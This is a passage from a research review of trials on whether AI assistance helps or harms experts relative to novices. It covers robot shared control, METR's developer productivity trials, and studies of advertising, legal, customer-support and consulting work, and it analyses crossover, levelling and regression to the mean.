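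Continuous guidance can also cause problems when it is wrong. De Winter and Dodou cite a simulator experiment in which the guidance increased collisions because it kept steering drivers along a path with objects in the middle. In another experiment, drivers used more physical effort because they disagreed with the guidance.

Guidance can also endanger drivers by failing suddenly. In an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues that Melman describes, guidance failed just before a bend, and drivers steered dangerously from side to side for a short time. If guidance also encourages drivers to speed, they will be going faster when it fails. Petermeijer and colleagues held speed constant, so their experiment could not measure this combined risk.

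Research on movement suggests why this happens. In an experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, people reached for a target while a robot pushed their hands sideways. They learned to compensate and reach straight, but when the robot stopped pushing, their hands swerved the other way. The expert who learned to steer fourteen degrees because a computer was pulling her back to ten would make the same mistake if the computer cut out, and the car would turn the full fourteen.

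De Winter and Dodou also argue that guidance may distract skilled drivers from what they can see on the road. Their evidence comes mostly from research on how people learn movements, not from trials of skilled drivers. In one experiment they cite, unlicensed learners drove with a vibrating seat. They kept to their lane better when the seat vibrated only while the car was outside a band around the lane's centre than when it vibrated only while the car was inside the band, and this advantage remained after the vibration stopped. Help that appears only after a large error may therefore suit novices too, but this result does not show how either form affects experts.

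### Untangling rope with a robot

Robot studies have compared experts and novices directly. In *AssistDLO*, Güler, Manschitz and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to untangle knots with two robot arms, which they controlled through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The researchers classed 10 as experts and 12 as naive users, based on how much experience each had of controlling robots this way. Each person tried four ropes under each of four conditions, with three minutes per attempt.

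In one condition, linear blending, the system estimated where the user wanted to grip the rope and pulled the robot's hand towards that point. The system's share of control was close to zero far from the point and rose to about 98% when the user reached it. Another condition used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a robot out of unsafe positions. The rule formed an invisible funnel above the rope, which steered the robot's hand down onto the rope and stopped the hand from knocking it aside. The fourth condition gave users only a three-dimensional view of the rope, which both forms of physical help also included.

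The counts below follow from the published success rates.

| Condition | Naive users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Linear blending | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Funnel | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

With the funnel, naive users improved significantly and experts did as well as before, which is levelling. Linear blending produced a crossover in the raw numbers, with naive users gaining two percentage points and experts losing ten. The average across both groups fell only from 76.1% to 72.7%, which does not show that they moved in opposite directions.

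Chance could easily explain the experts' loss, which amounts to four attempts. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 28 points to a gain of eight. Güler and colleagues report no significance test for the loss. Regression to the mean cannot explain it, because they grouped people by experience instead of by their scores in the trial.

The experts' ratings make the loss more plausible. They reported significantly more effort and less success with linear blending than with the three-dimensional view alone. They also found it harder to understand, rating it 4.82 out of 7 on that measure, compared with 6.00 for unassisted control. Güler and colleagues think that blending interferes when a user wants to approach the rope from an unusual angle to avoid part of the knot. An expert is probably more likely to plan such an approach, and the machine's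 input is weighted most heavily just when she is about to grip the rope.

The funnel is closer to an emergency aid, because its main constraint changes the user's command only when the robot's hand is about to leave the safe region. Experts succeeded as often with the funnel as without assistance, but they felt less in control. They preferred the three-dimensional view, which left all the steering to them.

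### An expert who preferred to work alone

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference between performance and preference. The system it describes combines a person's commands with those of an AI model trained to control robots from camera images and written instructions. The model has full control when the person does nothing. When the person moves the controls, one method weights both commands equally and another gives the person full control. A third gives the model nearly all the weight when the two commands point in the same direction, half when they are at right angles, and almost none when they are opposite.

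In the main study, 13 people who used a real robot arm succeeded in 34.5% of attempts on their own and in 64% to 77% with assistance. The model alone succeeded in only 8.3%, but it made many movements well and failed at particular points, where the user could correct it. An evaluator who compared only the overall success rates might have wrongly expected the model to make these people worse. To predict harm, an evaluator also needs to know how good the model's commands are at the moments when they affect the result.

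The weights also affected success. In simulation, weighting the two commands equally left the success rate unchanged at 44%, while the method that responded to disagreement raised it to 75%. One task required a long movement in the opposite direction to the model's command. Equal and opposite commands cancel out, so with equal weights the robot would barely move.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. In simulation, he succeeded more often and finished faster with assistance. On the real robot, he was 15.5% faster with assistance and succeeded equally often. Yet he ranked working without assistance first in both settings. On the real robot, he rated his workload at 27.5 out of 100 without assistance and between 36.7 and 44.2 with the three assistance methods.

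For someone who relies on a robot arm every day, extra effort could matter more than a few seconds saved. Lack of practice may explain part of it, since he had no training with the assistance and did not know which method he was using. In simulation he preferred to work alone even though two of the methods lowered his workload, so he may also have valued control for its own sake.

Two other experts took part in further tests. In ten simulated tasks, they succeeded in 98.8% of attempts without assistance and 92.6% to 97.4% with it, but successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with assistance instead of 46. Whether the assistance harmed their performance depends on how serious a failure is. When the task was closing a real drawer, success fell from 100% to 80% with equal blending and stayed at 100% with the method that responded to disagreement. If there were 20 attempts per method, which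 would fit the reported percentages, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

Time limits can also change the result. In another simulated test, unaided control succeeded in 47% of subtasks under the standard time limit and 87% when the limit was tripled. Assistance raised success to 95% under the standard limit. Assistance will look more helpful in a trial that gives experts too little time than in one that lets them finish at their own pace.

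### Simulated users with different levels of skill

Researchers can simulate users of any skill when real experts are scarce. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, simulated people using a joystick to move a robot arm to one of two cups and grasp that cup. The joystick moved only left and right, and a learned program translated each push into a movement of the whole arm. A single number set the users' skill, from choosing commands at random to nearly always choosing the best one available.

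Without shared control, the task took 45% longer for less skilled simulated users and 30% longer for highly skilled ones. This is levelling, because the assistance helped the less skilled users more but did not harm the highly skilled ones.

The design of the simulation partly explains this. The robot was given both possible goals in advance, and the user always wanted one of them, so the robot's help was nearly always right once it had identified the correct one. Some of the error came from the program that translated the joystick's movements, so even a perfectly skilled user could not remove it.

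Jeon and colleagues then simulated users who first moved towards one cup and later changed their minds. These users chose nearly perfect commands after the change, but if they changed late, the original system held them near the wrong cup. An expert would be most at risk in this situation, because she knows what to do and the machine is helping with a different goal. Training the program to keep movements towards both cups available largely solved the problem. A later experiment with ten students did not report results by skill, so it does not show whether the same pattern holds for people.

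### How many experts a convincing trial would need

None of these studies establishes that assistance makes skilled drivers or operators worse at their task. The strongest evidence is the linear blending result of Güler and colleagues, which comes from ten experts. The expert results of Zhou and colleagues come from only three. A trial would need about 270 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in success rate from 82.5% to 72.5%. At four attempts per person, that means about 67 experts, although comparing each expert's own results across conditions could reduce the number.

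The crash and insurance data have the opposite weakness, because they cover millions of vehicles but don't measure how well anyone drives. The lack of proven harm is therefore much more reassuring about automatic braking, which has a large benefit and rarely interferes with good driving, than about continuous steering or blended control. Evaluators should still treat harm to experts as a real possibility with the latter two, especially when the machine keeps pulling towards its own goal after the person has chosen another.

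## Trials of coding assistants

In coding, unlike in medicine and shared control, a randomised trial has found a clear average loss among experts using AI assistance. The loss was in time rather than accuracy, and the trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, that should take no more than two hours each. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used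 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were free to work without AI, so this mistaken belief may explain why they kept using tools that slowed them down.

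Screen recordings fit the idea that experts can spend more time prompting and checking than the tool saves. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code.

The extra time does not seem to have improved the work. Code quality looked similar with and without AI, and developers spent about as long on changes after review. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code is not always more useful. Regression to the mean cannot explain the slowdown, because the researchers compared tasks they had assigned at random.

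The trial alone cannot show a crossover, because it had no novices. Newcomers to the same projects might have worked faster with AI. They might also have worked more slowly, since developers reported that the tools performed poorly in large, complex codebases. The slowdown would then be due to the codebase rather than the developers' skill.

The closest thing to a comparison by skill is a comparison between tasks. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at an unfamiliar technique. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They collected the familiarity ratings only in the second half of the study, and the trial was too small to test such differences reliably.

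### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole task with little help. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
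|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later figures differs significantly from zero, but the change since early 2025 is less likely to be due to chance. A simple test that treats the estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the returning developers against the original group, and 0.03 for the new ones. Better tools may explain only part of the change, because the returning developers also had more practice with AI, and the new ones worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature.

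METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saved. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the experiment lost some of those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take an hour each with or without AI, and the other five take two hours each by hand or half an hour with AI. AI would cut her total from 15 hours to 7.5. If she holds back the second five to avoid having to do them by hand, the trial will show no time saved.

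Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks in the unaided group, the ones they finish are easier on average, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

The first trial probably had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown is still a fair estimate for the tasks that developers submitted, but it may be too pessimistic for their work as a whole.

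Refusals can also create a false crossover. If the experts who gain most from AI decline to take part, while novices agree to work with or without it, the remaining experts may do worse with AI even though experts in general do better. An evaluator should record who declines and which tasks people withhold, and compare both by skill level. It would also help to ask people how long they expect the withheld tasks to take with and without AI.

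No analysis can recover the missing data, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), gives a rough idea of how much it might matter. TFD estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and those resembled the ones with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large saving, so the 20% figure is not a best guess.

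Surveys avoid refusals but rely on the kind of self-estimates that proved wrong in 2025. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their AI use in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

METR dropped the unaided condition in its latest experiment, a pilot published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had the same task, so no one could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But because everyone also had AI, the pilot measures the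 benefit of a better model, not the assistance effect. A shared task also cannot show the advantage an expert has in her own codebase.

### Junior and senior developers

Early experiments with GitHub Copilot, which at first mainly suggested the next few lines of code, found large gains. Becker and colleagues describe one by Peng and colleagues, published in 2023, in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with Copilot. The task was short and standard, unlike most professional work. Less experienced developers tended to gain more.

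Cui and colleagues ran trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), developers with AI completed about 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the gain as concentrated among juniors, with little or no measurable gain for seniors who knew their codebase. This is levelling rather than crossover, unless the overall result for seniors masks a loss among the best of them. Becker and colleagues add that output counts like these can be misleading, because developers with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

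The setting of a study seems to matter more than the seniority of its participants. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity published up to 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure was statistically significant.

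The effect of AI assistance did not differ significantly between studies of students, experienced developers and mixed groups (p = 0.14). This is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because there were few studies and the test compared whole studies. The near-zero average for open source could still hide gains for juniors and losses for seniors.

Studies that compare developers by experience tend to find larger benefits for juniors, but their results for seniors are mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026) found six papers that discussed developers' experience. In some of them seniors gained less than juniors, and in another they had no significant gain. One paper found benefits only for experienced developers, while another found that experienced developers became less productive.

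Data on newer tools also look more like levelling. *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, describes a study by MIT and Wharton economists of 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Autocomplete tools raised productivity on individual tasks by about 40%. Developers who had also adopted both interactive and autonomous agents gained about 180% in total. Less active developers gained more, but gains were significant at every level of activity.

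Activity is a poor measure of skill, though, because a senior engineer who mostly designs systems and reviews others' work may write little code. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools. If they did so as they started a busy project, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

Some studies find amplification instead. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI helped people more if they knew the subject well. In one study it cites, AI narrowed skill differences when time was short, but experts benefited more when time was unlimited. This may be because a novice can hand in the AI's first attempt at once, while an expert needs time to improve it. A short test may therefore show levelling among people who would show amplification over a week.

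### Review work for senior developers

Senior developers can also lose time reviewing the extra code that others write with AI, as Xu and colleagues found in open-source projects after Copilot appeared. Their study examined an early tool, but more recent evidence suggests that agents also increase review work.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for review, by 23%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The increase in planned work completed was small and not statistically significant.

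Suppose a senior developer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on reviews. If she has 23% more to review and each review takes as long as before, reviews take 12.3 hours and leave 27.7 for her own work instead of 30. AI then has to make her about 8% more productive in those hours for her to get as much of her own work done as before. If each review takes longer, AI has to help even more.

Chen and Stratton's main results do not separate junior from senior staff, so they do not show who did the extra reviewing. Companies could spread this work more evenly or use AI for part of it.

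### Scoring a task by how much people finish

A study by Ma and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how the choice of score can make experts look worse than novices. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Everyone used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based mainly on how participants rated their own experience and confidence in data science.

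The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in, for example by treating a sharp drop in someone's activity as a sign of leaving. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This error, called label leakage, produced a model that seemed more than 90% accurate but only reproduced the assumptions behind the stand-in.

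| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all the code and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Built a model | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| Built a model without label leakage | 2 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| Average score for understanding the work | 51% | 22% |

Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's choices, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. Participants who left more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less. Two novices, both designers, completed every required part but scored zero for understanding.

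Novices did better than experts with the agent if only completion is scored. If only models without label leakage count, experts were slightly ahead, 25% to 17%, though with so few people the difference means little. A trial in which experts and novices did this task with and without AI could show a false crossover if it scored only completion, because novices would get credit for worthless models and the experts' checking would count as lost output.

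Expertise did not reliably prevent errors or poor understanding. Four experts were among the 11 people whose models had label leakage, and none of the 11 noticed it. Three experts scored zero for understanding, and experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. Participants who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a user's confidence instead of checking the work.

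This study does not measure the effect of AI assistance, because no one did the main task without AI. The time limit may have made experts look worse, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task. With more time, experts might have finished their more careful work, or they might have kept checking with little benefit.

For coding trials, a better measure than completion is the time until the work passes an independent review, including the reviewer's time. Becker and colleagues came close to this in 2025 by counting the time developers spent on changes after review, but they did not count the reviewers' time.

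### Novices who learn less

Novice programmers may produce more with AI and still learn less from the work. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn a new library with or without AI. The AI users did worse on a quiz that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find bugs.

The AI users were not significantly faster on average, so most of them did not gain speed in exchange for learning less. Those who handed the whole task to the AI saved some time but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which people used the AI, and in three of them people stayed mentally engaged and still learned well. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who learned well may have been more motivated or more able to begin with.

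Results from programming courses are mixed. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that AI had an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations on exam results, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). But three of the ten studies let students use AI during the exam, so they measured how well students perform with help rather than what they have learned. The pooled figure may therefore hide a loss of learning.

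If beginners lose the practice that would have made them experts, a company may later have fewer people who can catch the errors in AI-written code. A single quiz shortly after a task cannot show whether this happens, because developers may catch up as they keep using the library. An evaluator could instead test new developers without AI every few months, and compare those who had unrestricted access with those who had to attempt each problem before using AI.

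### Expert programmers and the models of late 2026

The 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence that AI makes expert programmers slower on average. METR's later estimates suggest that AI saves time, even though the experiment probably missed many of the tasks and people with the most to gain. Models have also improved a lot since then, as the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 shows. Most experts probably now finish most coding tasks faster with AI than without it.

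Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 people working on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which one person produced work that would have taken an estimated 12 or more hours without AI rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. But experts usually do the tasks they specialise in, and they do them faster than an average experienced engineer would. METR (2026) points out in another analysis that estimates based on such an engineer therefore probably overstate the time AI saves.

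AI assistance may still harm experts on short tasks in code they know thoroughly, especially where the right answer depends on unwritten knowledge. Better models reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. People still have to check such work, and this burden may be the harm most likely to persist, because it can grow as agents produce more code.

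No published trial has compared experts and novices with and without a model from late 2026. Such a trial would have to pay developers enough to accept working without AI, and it would probably have to assign tasks instead of letting developers choose them. To give experts the advantage of familiarity, the evaluator could take tasks from the backlogs of the experts' own projects and give the same tasks to competent programmers who had never seen the code. If AI sped up the newcomers and slowed down the experts, the trial would have found the crossover that METR's 2025 trial could not test for.

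## Trials of writing, legal and customer-support tools

Unlike METR's 2025 coding trial, several trials of writing, legal and office work included both stronger and weaker participants. Two, one on advertising copy and one on law exams, reported that the strongest participants did worse with AI. The advertising result is good evidence of harm to experts but not quite a crossover. Regression to the mean could explain much of the law result.

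### Advertising copy

Chen and Chan (2024) reported in *Large Language Model in Creative Work* that AI harmed skilled writers as a ghostwriter but not as a sounding board. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 355 college-educated people recruited online, some of them marketing experts, wrote an advertisement for a phone case. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 write the copy (the ghostwriter), and some wrote their own and asked GPT-4 for feedback (the sounding board). Chen and Chan ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted the clicks.

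Experts who used GPT-4 as a ghostwriter did worse than experts without AI. Non-experts did not benefit significantly from the ghostwriter, so the result is not a crossover, which requires a gain among novices. GPT-4 produced levelling when used as a sounding board. Non-experts wrote better ads and closed the gap with experts, who did no worse.

The trial could have missed a moderate benefit of ghostwriting for non-experts. If the groups were equal in size, each combination of expertise and condition had about 59 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Ghostwriting may therefore have caused a real crossover, helping non-experts and harming experts, that the trial was too small to confirm. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the experts' loss,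 because they were compared with other experts who had no AI.

Chen and Chan attribute the loss to anchoring. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reviews the experiment, describes textual evidence. Ads from the ghostwriter condition differed least from one another in meaning, and people who used the ghostwriter revised their drafts less. Non-experts who used the sounding board wrote ads closer in meaning to experts' ads.

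This evidence fits anchoring, but it could also mean that experts stopped working once they saw an acceptable draft, which happens often in online experiments. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with few or no changes and spent an average of three minutes editing.

Clicks are a better measure than most trials of writing use, because they come from real readers instead of graders. But they are only a rough measure of an ad's quality, because a misleading ad can attract clicks without selling anything. Platforms also choose who sees each ad, so two equally good ads can reach different audiences.

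### Business writing

In an early experiment by Noy and Zhang, about 450 professionals wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, worked about 40% faster and got grades about 18% higher, and the initial inequality between participants halved. The gap could have narrowed without their skills becoming more equal, because people who submit nearly the same text will get similar grades whatever their skill. The best writers' grades could also have fallen slightly without affecting the average much.

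The Argentine email experiment by Cruces and colleagues is clearer, because it reports each education group's results with and without AI. Both groups scored higher with the chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which narrowed the gap between them by about 75%. Scores among people with AI still varied widely, so the gap did not narrow just because everyone reached the top of the scale.

The more educated participants used the chatbot somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts, which helps explain why the gap did not close completely. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to do well even if they put in little effort. But in the follow-up without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the original task. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, about 0.17 standard deviations.

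The assistant narrowed the gap between education groups, but this result is weak evidence of how it affects experts. Cruces and colleagues designed the task to require no specialist knowledge, and the more educated group included people who had completed just over half of a degree. An assistant could help this group on average and still harm an experienced business analyst.

### Law exams

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, studied students who took law exams with and without GPT-4. The reported results are a crossover, since students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal and students at the top did worse. According to Duncan's Legal Cheek article, *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, 48 students sat one exam without AI, had some training in writing prompts, and then sat another with GPT-4. Scores rose by 29% on average and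 by 45% among low performers, but fell by 20% among students at the top of the class.

Duncan presents these figures as percentage changes in scores, but figures like these could also be changes in percentile rank. The difference matters because regression to the mean could explain a fall of 20 percentile places much more easily than a 20% fall in scores.

Suppose marks average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and both exams are equally hard. The top quarter of students would average about 83 on the first exam. A 20% fall would take them to 66, which is below the class average. Regression to the mean can't explain the whole fall, because it moves a group towards the average but not past it.

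If the figure refers to percentile ranks and the correlation between marks on the two exams is 0.5, regression to the mean would account for about 16 of the 20 places. The same students start at around the 90th percentile. Even if GPT-4 has no effect, they should average a mark of about 76 on the second exam, which is around the 74th percentile.

A later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), describes the earlier finding more cautiously. It says that AI had "no effect or a slightly negative effect" on top students, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of a fifth of their marks. It also cites the exam study as an example of research with imperfectly matched treatment and control groups.

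Regression to the mean alone would produce changes of about equal size at the top and bottom of the class, so it can't explain the average gain or why the bottom gained more than the top lost. GPT-4 therefore probably helped weaker students. It significantly improved results on multiple-choice questions but not on essays, and top students had less room to improve on multiple choice.

A real loss among top students is still plausible. With basic prompts, GPT-4 alone performed like a mediocre student, so top students could easily have lost marks by following its advice. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone did better than the average student who had access to it, so some students may have lost marks by using it badly. The exam study is therefore only suggestive evidence of a crossover.

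### Legal drafting

For the later paper, Choi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 60 law students did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student did some tasks with GPT-4 and others without it, and the graders did not know which ones had been done with GPT-4.

| Task | Change in quality with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
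| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

On the tasks where GPT-4 improved quality most, it helped less skilled students significantly more than skilled ones. Choi and colleagues describe this as an equalising effect. The pattern looks like levelling, without the clear losses among the top students that the exam study found.

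The trial may overstate even the levelling, because students' marks on the tasks they did without AI served as both the measure of skill and the baseline. Split sampling would avoid this, but with only four tasks per student, the skill ratings would be very noisy.

GPT-4 saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time. This does not fit the simple model of prompting and checking, in which people who work quickly save less. Skilled students may have checked drafts faster, or faster students may have been no more skilled than slower ones.

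Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) reports on a more recent study of law students. It concludes that AI helps most with specific, well-defined tasks, particularly when lawyers can assess its output, and may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning. If so, strong lawyers might benefit more than weak ones on difficult work, because they can better check the output. But the participants were students doing fairly structured tasks, and even the best student in a class is not equivalent to a lawyer with 20 years of practice.

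### Customer support

In the largest of these workplace studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, new or less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the performance of the most experienced changed little.

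That is levelling in speed, but the quality results come closer to a crossover because the less skilled agents improved while the most skilled declined slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by an index of agents' earlier speed, success in resolving problems and customer satisfaction.

An index of past performance measures skill much better than job title does, but it is subject to regression to the mean. To rule this out, the evaluator has to compare top agents who have the assistant with agents who ranked equally highly at the same time but did not yet have it. Gains among new agents are less prone to this problem, because luck does not affect how long someone has worked for a company.

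A small loss of quality among the best agents would make sense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spreads the best agents' methods to everyone else. The best agents would then have little to learn from it, and could do slightly worse if they accepted suggested replies that were quicker to send but suited the customer less. Whether they do worse overall depends on how the company weighs extra resolved problems against lower customer satisfaction.

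AI can have the opposite effect in customer-facing work if it changes which customers people deal with. *Harnessing Abundance* describes a field experiment by Jia and colleagues at a telemarketing company, where AI handled the first, routine stage of calls and passed serious customers on to human agents. Skilled agents used the time this freed to invent new sales scripts and gained most. Less skilled agents faced a steady stream of demanding customers, and many felt overloaded and wished for standard answers. Unlike the support assistant, which helped weak agents with their existing work, the telemarketing system caused amplification by removing the easy part of the job and leaving them with the part they found hardest.

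### Consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) studied 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first completed an assessment without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each to work without AI, with an April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with the same model and a short guide to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, work the researchers chose because GPT-4 was good at it. On a ten-point scale, their results averaged 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the guide. Consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

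The study is well known for finding that weaker consultants gained most from AI. Cruces and colleagues give the improvements as about 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half. These figures compare each half's score with AI to its score on the unaided assessment, which was also used to divide the consultants into halves. Regression to the mean therefore inflates the bottom half's gain and shrinks the top half's.

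The published results show how large this effect could be. A consultant who scored one point higher on the assessment scored only about 0.17 points higher on the later task. Suppose the bottom half averaged 4 on the assessment, the top half averaged 5, and GPT-4 then helped everyone equally. The two halves would average about 5.68 and 5.86 on the later task, improvements of 42% and 17%, which are almost the same as the reported ones.

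So the difference between the two halves could arise without any levelling. The figure of 0.17 comes from all the consultants, with and without AI, so it does not rule out some real levelling. The researchers could test for levelling by comparing consultants with and without AI within each half.

GPT-4 probably did not harm even the best consultants on this task. An unaided consultant two standard deviations above average would have scored about 5.3, below the average for consultants using GPT-4. Weaker consultants may have gained more than stronger ones, or everyone may have gained equally, but there is no sign of a crossover, in which the tool helps novices and harms experts.

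The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to give the wrong answer. The spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary information, but the interview notes included details that changed the conclusion.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
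| Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

AI clearly harmed accuracy among people who were good at this kind of work. The published results do not break this loss down by skill, so they do not show whether the best consultants lost more. The advice formula gives a reason to expect that they did. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, the 24-point fall from 84% to 60% means consultants with the guide gave up about 29% of their right answers. People who would have been right 40% of the time would lose less than 12 points if they gave up the same share. But nobody gains when the advice is always wrong, so this task alone would not produce a crossover.

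Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations more coherent when the consultants had used AI, even when the recommendations were wrong. A senior colleague who reviews such work for clarity and reasoning could therefore be more likely to approve a mistake. Consultants did worse with GPT-4 and the guide than with GPT-4 alone, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

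### Trials in which stronger people gained more

A field experiment by Otis and colleagues is the clearest evidence against assuming that AI helps weak performers most. AI advice helped Kenyan entrepreneurs who had been doing well and harmed those who had been doing badly. Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because it would narrow the gap between the two groups.

The results may differ from those in customer support because entrepreneurs have to do more with the advice. A support agent gets a reply she can read and send within seconds, while an entrepreneur gets suggestions about prices, products or advertising and has to choose the ones that suit the business and carry them out. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, weaker entrepreneurs tended to do worse when they followed the AI's suggestions. In terms of the advice formula, they may have followed bad advice nearly as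 often as good advice, with stronger entrepreneurs being more selective.

In two smaller experiments in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' review, AI also helped stronger participants more. In one, Roldán-Monés had 129 students prepare for a debating competition, some of them with GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 were 9% more likely to win, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only the top performers benefited. This is weak evidence that AI amplifies existing differences in skill.

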